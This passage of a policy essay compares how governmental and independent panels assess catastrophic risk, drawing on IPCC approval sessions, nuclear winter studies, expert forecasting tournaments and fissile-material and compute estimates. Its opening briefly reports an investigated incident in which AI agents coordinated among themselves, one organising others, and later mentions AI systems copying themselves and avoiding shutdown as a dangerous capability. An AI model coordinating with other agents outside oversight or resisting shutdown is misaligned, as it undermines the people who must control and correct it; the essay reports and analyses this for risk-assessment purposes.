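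The panel's thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, according to Oweke, and critics found fault with the first one within about two weeks. A note in that brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a human-like mind, but elsewhere the panel writes that agents "willingly" risked their own reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this attributes a motive to the agents despite the panel's own warning. Reviewers are good at catching this sort of inconsistency, and the panel could have corrected it before publication.

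More review would have done less to resolve the main objection from Tucker and colleagues, who think the panel treated a failure of corporate conduct as a technical mystery about AI models. In their view, holding companies legally liable would give governments enough reason to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. They also ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief. The panel's experts could have heard all this in advance and still disagreed. But if the panel had sent a draft to such critics, it would have had to answer them or record the disagreement, and readers would have had both views from the start.

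Panels independent of governments still face the trade-off. METR acknowledges that the Hugging Face case involved so much material that its investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The datasets also missed a small part of the agent activity under investigation. OpenAI's own understanding kept changing because the company was still investigating while METR worked.

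The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. They went back because their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and again because they had noted in their second that the data were incomplete. At first they took "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They did not learn until the third visit that it was a name, usually for an agent that had done much to organise the others. If METR had published after the first visit, its report could have come out about two weeks earlier, but it would have contained that mistake.

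## Do non-governmental panels speak more plainly?

Governments sometimes remove well-supported findings from the IPCC's summaries, so the belief that official involvement keeps scientists from speaking plainly has a basis. In the best-documented case, delegates in Berlin in April 2014 deleted charts that compared the greenhouse gas emissions of richer and poorer countries. But they kept most of the bleak numbers about warming, and scientists who don't answer to any government can also be guarded about catastrophe.

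### How governments approve a summary line by line

The Berlin session dealt with the IPCC's 2014 volume on mitigation, or limiting climate change. The authors had condensed about 2,000 pages into a Summary for Policymakers of about 30. Governments had influenced the draft summary before the session began. Experts and officials had sent more than 38,000 comments on the volume, and the authors had rewritten parts of the summary in response.

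The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, described the meeting in *At the IPCC*, published in the London Review of Books. A screen shows the draft one sentence at a time, and government delegates must approve or reject each one. If somebody objects, the scientists who led the relevant chapter explain their evidence and often offer new wording. The chair can send a harder dispute to a smaller group, which negotiates a text and brings it back to the full meeting.

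All the governments have to agree on the summary's wording. If they cannot agree on a passage, the session can delete it, although the chapters and a longer Technical Summary keep the material, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). This rule favours governments that want less in the summary, because they only have to keep objecting to a sentence, while a government that wants to keep it must persuade all the others.

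The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), a detailed record of the session, shows what this did to individual sentences.

| Subject | Authors' draft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of emissions | Faster from 2000 to 2010 than in each of the three previous decades | Continued growth from 1970 to 2010, with larger absolute increases towards the end |
| Fossil fuels | The source of 80% of emissions growth from 2000 to 2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes contributed about 78% of the increase from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
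| Carbon dioxide since 1750 | More than half, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years | About half came in the last 40 years |
| Upper end of warming | Higher temperatures cannot be excluded | Deleted |

The first three findings stayed in the summary, but their wording became harder to read. Saudi Arabia had wanted the fossil fuel sentence to cover four decades and to leave out the words "fossil fuels". Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, replied that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility", and a small group then found wording that covered both periods. Canada, a developed country, also objected and proposed saying only that emissions had risen in each of the previous four decades. Elsewhere, the summary still gave the comparison that the authors wanted, showing that emissions grew by an average of 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2010, against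 1.3% over the previous thirty years.

For anyone interested in catastrophic risk, the more important deletion was the sentence saying that warming could exceed the projected range because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. China suggested deleting it, and the other delegates agreed. The sentence may have seemed redundant because the authors had just widened the range, but the delegates removed a warning about the worst case with little argument. Government delegates can also make a summary more informative. In the same paragraph of the summary, Saint Lucia and Norway persuaded the meeting to restore central estimates of warming that the authors had taken out.

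### What the Berlin meeting deleted

The longest dispute was over how to group countries. The authors had sorted them into the World Bank's four income groups to show how much each group emitted and how quickly its emissions were growing. They told delegates that income was the most important single determinant of a country's emissions, and that grouping by region would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

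Several developing countries objected. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they feared that focusing on current income would distract from rich countries' past emissions and unfairly burden countries that had only recently become better off. Both sides knew that negotiators would draw on the summary for the new climate agreement that governments expected to sign in Paris the following year. The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary* cites newspaper reports that the objectors thought the charts would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should cut emissions.

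They also had a technical argument. The Bahamas pointed out that countries move between income groups over time, so a chart that keeps each country in one group can misrepresent how emissions changed. Third World Resurgence, a magazine published in Malaysia, reported another complaint, that the IPCC normally groups countries in other ways. These are reasonable points about method, and an independent panel would have had to answer them too. But Bolivia's written statement accepted that the income groups might be appropriate for scientific results and objected to their use in making policy, which suggests that method was not Bolivia's main problem.

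After three days, the authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote and to use four similar groups. Several countries refused. On the Friday evening, Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the volume's three co-chairs, told the full meeting that there was no agreement. Delegates then cut three charts based on income and one based on region, along with two paragraphs and part of a third. One country suggested that the summary should at least tell readers which chapters contained the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this, and delegates removed those references too.

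The cuts also removed a comparison between counting emissions where goods are produced and counting them where goods are consumed. Counting by consumption makes importing countries responsible for some of the emissions from factories abroad, so it tends to favour large exporters such as China. Many delegates regretted losing the comparison. A government that blocks a passage for one reason can easily lose information that would have helped its case.

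The full report kept all of this material. The IPCC (2014) attached several governments' objections to the official record of the session, some of which list the figures where the income groups still appear: three in the Technical Summary, four in the first chapter and two in the fifth. Thirteen delegations entered reservations, including the Bahamas, India, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. At the next session, the IPCC recorded a Saudi request that anyone presenting the relevant parts of the Technical Summary mention those reservations.

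The deletions therefore made the findings less prominent, which is still a serious loss. Broome thought nobody would read a report as long as the full one, and the short summary attracts far more attention than the Technical Summary.

The section on international cooperation had a similar history. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist mainly responsible for it, complained to the co-chairs that governments had "fundamentally revised or rejected" parts of the summary. His letter appeared as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* In a follow-up, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he explained that governments had cut passages that conflicted with their positions in climate negotiations, without disputing the science. The co-chairs replied, in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process* (2014), that he had raised "relevant and important questions".

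Other authors felt they had lost control of a text that would carry their names. Daily Nous' *Service to the Planet, Sentence-by-Sentence* quotes Broome's account of a late-night break when delegates huddled in a corner to agree on wording while the scientists watched. Authors who cannot accept the outcome can withdraw their names, as some did in the 1990s after governments changed a passage on how economists value human lives in different countries.

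### The case for letting governments approve the text

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by people who had worked on the volume, including one by Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx. Edenhofer denied that the document had become a summary by policymakers, because he thought it still rested firmly on the science. But he regretted the loss of material that judged past climate policies. In his view, the IPCC will become less relevant to policy unless it finds a way to include such judgements in texts that governments approve.

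Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who also helped write the volume, defended government approval more strongly. They argue in *Political implications of data presentation* that shielding the scientists from governments would probably make the summary less relevant. Approval gives governments a sense of ownership, and without it the IPCC would produce just another technical report.

Government ownership of a summary helps in negotiations. De Pryck describes the "perceived binding force" of an approved summary, which means governments are not expected to question its statements later in UN climate talks. Even if a minister dislikes a finding, her own delegation had the chance to object and accepted the wording. Governments would not face the same pressure to accept a university panel's findings.

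However, approval binds governments only to what remains in the text. Several of the delegations that entered reservations in Berlin wrote that they would not consider themselves bound by the income groups. Approval therefore helps most with findings that few governments object to, such as how much emissions have risen, and least with findings about which governments should do more.

Summaries may also exaggerate. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Roger Pielke discusses a preprint in which Galiani and colleagues claim that IPCC summaries make more extreme statements than the underlying reports. Pielke calls the findings preliminary because the researchers had not released their data. If the findings hold up, they would make it harder to argue that governments always tone scientists down. They would not contradict what happened in Berlin, because a summary can make stronger statements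 about the climate and still avoid comparisons between countries.

### Caution without governments

Scientists may understate a danger without any official asking them to. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". It argued that researchers are trained to value restraint, scepticism and moderation, so an alarming result strikes them as less professional than a mild one. When two estimates are plausible, these habits push scientists towards the lower one.

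*Climate change prediction* points to studies that compared predictions with what happened later and showed that scientists had under-predicted at least some key features of global warming, particularly in the IPCC's assessments of physical science. The researchers acknowledge that over-prediction also happens, but less often. They examined cases including the loss of ozone over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

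RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, doubted the thesis and argued that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. Suppose scientists can calculate how much sea levels will rise as warmer water expands, but have no reliable model of how quickly an ice sheet could break up. If they publish only what they can calculate, their total will be too low, even if none of them is afraid of sounding dramatic. RealClimate also warned that the thesis is too convenient, because it lets people dismiss any scientist who doubts a frightening scenario as timid.

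That warning is fair. A general tendency to understate doesn't prove that a particular estimate is too low, and a panel that raised all its estimates to compensate would introduce a new error. But whether the members of an academic panel dislike drama or trust only what they can measure, they will tend to say least about the dangers that are hardest to quantify, even without governments involved.

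### Two assessments of nuclear winter

Nuclear winter allows a more direct test, because a non-governmental body and a government-backed committee assessed it at almost the same time. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science* suggesting that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block sunlight and chill whole continents.

The US Defense Department paid the National Research Council, the operating arm of the American scientific academies, to examine the idea. A committee chaired by George Carrier, a Harvard applied mathematician, wrote *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). The non-governmental study came from the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of an international federation of scientific academies and unions. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries,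 including the Soviet Union, took part in SCOPE's ENUWAR project on the environmental consequences of nuclear war. Scientific bodies and private foundations supported the work.

Both groups had to rely on similar evidence, since nobody could test the effects of a nuclear war directly. They estimated how much of a city would burn, how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay in the air, and then used climate models to work out the effect on temperature. Carrier's committee assumed a war of 6,500 megatons that produced 180 million tonnes of smoke, but thought that anything from 20 million to 650 million tonnes was plausible. SCOPE's scientists finished later and could make more use of three-dimensional climate models, which simulate how winds spread the smoke and how oceans reduce the cooling.

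The two groups reached similar conclusions about the atmosphere. Carrier's committee found a clear possibility of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone, an uncomfortable finding for a department that planned for nuclear war. SCOPE's scientists also judged severe cooling possible. Both groups stressed the uncertainties, and neither put a probability on that outcome.

SCOPE was much bolder about the effects on people. Its second volume, on farming and ecosystems, concluded that the loss of harvests and food trade could kill more people than the explosions, including people in countries that no weapon had hit. Carrier's committee had no equivalent finding because it studied only the atmosphere. The non-governmental panel was therefore bolder mainly because it studied a wider question. Even a sponsor that lets scientists answer freely can limit what readers learn by choosing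 the question.

The comparison is an imperfect test of independence because the two studies drew on the same small field, and Turco, who led the 1983 paper, also co-wrote SCOPE's volume on the atmosphere. This shared expertise probably explains much of the agreement.

### How much candour is left to gain on AI

Neither government-backed report on AI is known to use line-by-line approval, so governments cannot do to them what they did in Berlin. The International AI Safety Report also does not limit its writers to peer-reviewed research, so they can use a worrying result soon after it appears. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that the report relies on its expert authors to pick high-quality sources, judged partly by their originality and by how openly they describe their methods and limitations.

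Most of the remaining limits come from what the two bodies were set up to do. A non-governmental panel could recommend policies, which both official reports avoid. Its members could say, for example, that companies should not train a certain kind of system until they can control it. The panel would lose credibility with some readers, because a government that rejected the recommendation could more easily dismiss the evidence as advocacy. Publishing the assessment and the recommendations separately would reduce that problem, though probably not remove it.

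A non-governmental panel could also compare companies by name. The official reports mention companies, and the UN panel's brief dealt with a specific failure at OpenAI, but some non-governmental groups have gone further and published grades that rank developers by the quality of their safeguards.

A non-governmental panel's greatest advantage may be its freedom to criticise governments. The delegates in Berlin fought hardest over information that could be used to assign responsibility to particular countries. The equivalent for AI might be a table showing which governments let companies deploy highly capable agents without reporting serious incidents, or which have weakened their own rules. The UN panel's members are free to publish such a table, but the UN's member states will decide who serves on the panel after 2029, so some members may prefer to avoid the subject. A university panel would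 have less reason to avoid it, unless it relied on money from a government it would be criticising.

Independence from governments would do less to help a panel state plainly how likely a catastrophe is. The UN panel gave no probability in its September brief, though no government stopped it from doing so, and the SCOPE scientists gave none for nuclear winter. A non-governmental panel would have to overcome the same professional caution, perhaps by asking each member for an estimate and publishing the full range.

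A non-governmental panel might also be reluctant to offend the companies that give it information. METR, which no government controls, has admitted holding back some unflattering claims.

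## How well do experts judge AI risk?

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve, and they disagree so widely about the likelihood of catastrophe that a panel's answer may depend mostly on who sits on it. Making panels independent of governments would fix neither problem. Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks specialists for numerical predictions and later compares them with what happened.

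### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. About half were specialists, typically from universities, research labs and think tanks. The rest were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political events a year or two ahead.

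The organisers wanted participants to argue as well as predict. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main steps. Participants first submitted forecasts alone, then talked in online teams made up of only specialists or only superforecasters. Later the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists, and the members debated again before submitting new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

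Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar explains that the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. Participants could also win prizes for good written explanations.

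The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The organisers counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the specialists' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Only about 30 AI specialists took part, so replacing a few of them could have shifted their median.

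Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite months of argument. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk of being proved wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

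Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by the time they came. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a more intensive version, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven "concerned" experts and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic's estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned expert's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually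 changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

The 22 also looked for questions, usually ones that would be answered by 2030, whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even this answer would be expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points. Better evaluations would help a panel, but its members may still disagree about extinction.

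### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these were about AI systems' results on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
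|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, academic and professional knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance is not wrong merely because it happens. But all four surprises were in the same direction. They partly reflect one underlying trend, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four separate errors would be.

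The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, perhaps because they knew the field. They may instead have done better because they expect more from technology, which would also explain why they overestimated carbon capture more than the superforecasters did. The median specialist expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

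The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

Results from other tests are similar but less one-sided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters kept guessing too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses five benchmarks from a survey of predictions for 2025. The median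 forecast was close on four of them but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills, one of the capabilities a risk panel would most need to judge.

### A standing panel

In June 2025 the institute began a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier developers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer questions. The institute picks the experts itself, so LEAP is a non-governmental panel, but its members answer surveys instead of writing a joint report.

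On many questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess. For example, the median expert's central forecast was that 18% of American work hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030. The same expert gave 9% as a 25th percentile, meaning a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Panellists also explain their reasoning in writing.

Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. A panel that published only its members' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty in their forecasts.

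Most LEAP forecasts concern 2030 or later, but some can already be compared with results. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still much too low, but the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

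The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a similar case from spring 2026. Panellists predicted the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly eight months of the year remained, so the forecast is probably too low.

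The newest survey, from May and June 2026, is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

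Experts and superforecasters both thought a smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%.

### Separating capabilities from catastrophe

Any panel can make its forecast more useful by estimating the risk of catastrophe separately for different speeds of AI progress. If experts think rapid progress makes catastrophe more likely but underestimate the chance of rapid progress, a single overall estimate will be too low. With separate estimates, a minister can watch how fast AI develops and use the figure that fits.

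Estimates of catastrophic risk are much harder to check than capability forecasts. In the tournament, people who predicted near-term events well were no more likely than others to hold any particular view of long-term risk. A panel should score its past forecasts in every edition so readers know how far to trust its new ones about benchmarks or time horizons. It should also tell them that a good score is little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

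There is also no proven way to calculate the risk. Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear accident by assigning probabilities to the component failures and human errors that could cause it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that this works when people can list in advance how a system might fail, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI. Most studies of catastrophic AI risk describe scenarios without giving probabilities, and it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts.

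The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. Readers of the tournament report noticed that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee thought specialists and superforecasters would be less affected by the wording. A panel could test this by asking its own members the question both ways.

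LEAP also had trouble with wording. One question asked panellists to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030, which is not quite the same as asking what they expected to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented the answers, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The correction was possible because the institute had published the question in full. Outsiders can't catch such a mistake when a panel publishes only its conclusions.

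### Who chooses the experts?

The "concerned" experts in the 2023 exercise came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and from the wider effective altruism community, where many people worry about AI. That made sense for a study of disagreement, but a panel drawn only from the concerned experts would have put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 20%, and one drawn only from the sceptics would have put it at 0.12%, even with every member answering honestly.

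Recruitment probably affected the larger tournament too. About 42% of its specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter said that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists who finished may therefore have been unusually committed to the subject.

LEAP sought prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Its median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. An overall estimate would presumably fall between the two, below the 12% from the tournament's AI specialists. The surveys were four years apart and worded differently, so how the experts were chosen may explain only part of the difference.

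Balancing a panel by profession would not be enough, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Region may matter more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, found a large gap between the forecasts of Asian and North American respondents.

No one who selects a panel is neutral, including the governments behind the two official reports. A university would tend to pick people its professors know, and a foundation would tend to pick people it already funds. A non-governmental panel could limit this bias by taking nominations from several groups that disagree, publishing its selection rules, and asking members for their estimates before they start work. Readers could then see how closely the panel's conclusions match what its members believed at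 the start.

### Consensus or recorded disagreement?

Bommasani argues that clear consensus on specific topics would help policymakers choose measures that are feasible and supported by research, and he wants the AI research conference NeurIPS to organise efforts to reach it. He notes that the IPCC's authors reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. If they can't agree, they can describe alternative interpretations in the report.

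The Delphi method, which two researchers at the RAND Corporation invented in the 1950s, is a more formal way to build consensus. A facilitator collects experts' forecasts and reasons, summarises them and sends the summary back to the group. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, the method assumes that groups generally forecast better than individuals. The tournament supports that assumption, but the improvement came from taking the median of separate forecasts, which didn't require experts to agree. Long discussion produced little agreement. This makes a stronger case for pooling experts' judgements than for negotiating a common one.

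Consensus works well for questions that evidence can settle, such as whether AI agents have violated their instructions in tests. But a statement about the probability of extinction would have to be very vague for someone who estimates 0.12% and someone who estimates 20% to both accept it.

A minister would learn more if a panel published the spread of its forecasts as well as the median. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. A report with only the median would have left out the forecasts that now look more realistic. The spread also has to appear in the short version that most people read. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of another LEAP survey lacked the nuance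 of the full report. The company has an interest in how people see superforecasters, but a panel that puts its range in an appendix would invite the same complaint.

When a panel shows its disagreements, a company that opposes regulation can quote the lowest estimate, and an official who prefers to wait can cite the range as proof that nobody knows. The panel can also give a weakly supported view more prominence than it deserves. Recording how many members dissent, who they are and why they disagree would help with this, because readers could see whether a view is held by one member or half the panel. It would also address the complaint that the UN panel smoothed over its members' differences.

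People who disagree about a probability may still agree about what to do. When tournament participants divided an extra $10,000 among different risks, specialists and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 exercise wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". These participants were willing to spend weeks thinking about human extinction, so a more typical group might be less concerned. A panel could ask its members a similar question and publish the answers beside their probability estimates.

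## What can a panel find out without the companies' help?

A panel with no access to AI companies can estimate their computing power, test the models they release and compare what they publish about safety. It can learn much less about how companies use their models internally, which matters most for judging the risk of losing control of AI. The International Panel on Fissile Materials has had a similar problem for twenty years, because most countries with nuclear weapons keep the size of their uranium and plutonium stocks secret.

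### How outsiders estimate secret nuclear stocks

Researchers at the International Panel on Fissile Materials begin with official declarations. The panel's *Fissile material stocks* uses official data for American and British weapons material, and takes most of its figures for civilian plutonium from reports that governments send to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

If a government has declared nothing, researchers reconstruct its production history. Official histories and declassified records can show when a plant opened and closed, and satellite images show where plants are and sometimes whether they are running. From this, researchers estimate how much material the country made, subtract what it has since used or destroyed, and add a margin of error for whatever they had to guess.

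One missing fact can make an outside estimate much less certain, as happened with China's plutonium. Wright (2011) recalls in *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production* that he and Lisbeth Gronlund relied heavily on a Chinese-language history of the weapons programme to work out how the country's plutonium reactors had operated. Their estimate was very uncertain because they had little good information about the second reactor's power. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, later made a new estimate, and the panel now uses his work.

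The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010) had enough evidence to estimate the fissile material stocks of six countries that had not declared them: China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. It also critically reviewed the American and British declarations.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives the latest totals in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium, but only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium, were in weapons or available for them. The panel's scientists give national figures in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

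| Country | Enriched uranium in or available for weapons (tonnes) | Plutonium in or available for weapons (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 ± 120 | 88 ± 8 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 |
| France | 25 ± 6 | 6 ± 1 |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 ± 3 | 2.9 ± 0.6 |
| Pakistan | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 ± 0.1 |
| India | None listed | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| North Korea | Uncertain | 0.04 |

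The margin of error on Russia's uranium alone is nearly twice the combined stocks of France, the United Kingdom, China, Pakistan and Israel. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia’s nuclear complex* (2009) put Russia's total at about 950 tonnes, with a margin of at least 30% either way, compared with about 18% now. The current estimate of the total is also lower, partly because Russia has eliminated some of its material.

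Governments have done little to confirm or correct these estimates, because most of those with the figures still keep them secret. The closest thing to a check is on warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate warhead numbers partly from the panel's work on fissile material and partly from what they can observe of each country's forces. They put Russia's military stockpile at perhaps 4,400 warheads, and in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that it was about 4,600. The two figures are close, but they are little help in estimating how much uranium Russia has in storage.

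Corrections are more likely to come from other researchers. A 2014 analysis suggested that France's main enrichment plant was smaller and ran for less time than people had assumed. It put the French stock of weapon-grade uranium between 6 ± 2 and 10 ± 2 tonnes. The panel still lists 25 ± 6 tonnes and reports the lower estimate in a note. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong by more than its stated margin.

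The method also works less well when governments stop publishing. China last declared its civilian plutonium for the end of 2016, and the panel still has to use that figure. Even a current declaration may be unverified. Countries declared about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium for the end of 2024, but only about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

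Despite these problems, the panel has given the public usable estimates of stocks that governments would not describe. Making fissile material takes large industrial plants, and the biggest producers stopped making it for weapons decades ago, so an estimate stays useful for years. AI companies also need large buildings full of equipment, but outsiders cannot tell from the buildings what a model can do, and its abilities may change within months.

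### Estimating computing power

The closest equivalent to a fissile material estimate is an estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An analyst multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the training run in seconds.

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 35% of their rated speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

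100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

Small doubts about each number add up. If the chips might have achieved 25% to 45% of their rated speed, and the run might have lasted 60 to 120 days, the total could be anywhere from 1.3 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26. The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, even if the analyst knows exactly how many chips the company used.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps a database of such estimates. The first model it estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

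These counts include only models whose training compute Epoch AI can estimate. If a company discloses too little about a closed model, one that people can use only through the company's own services, the count omits it, however large it is. A gap in the 2026 figures would therefore mean that the published trend increasingly described the more open companies, and would not show that training runs had become smaller. A regulator whose rules applied above 10^26 operations might then have to rely on a developer's own statement of whether its model exceeded that threshold.

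Epoch AI also estimates companies' total computing power. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power. That capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the 2025 figure into the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI assigns a range of plausible values to each uncertain input and publishes a 90% interval with the result, much as the fissile panel publishes its margins.

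Analysts can't work out the size of a single training run from a company's total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Companies rarely disclose this split, so analysts can't safely apply the same fraction to another company or year.

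Training compute is also a rough guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI trained on more data than any earlier model, although testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. This may be because other companies had better training methods. A panel could use compute estimates to identify which companies can train a frontier model, but it would then have to test the models to judge their capability.

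### Testing models after release

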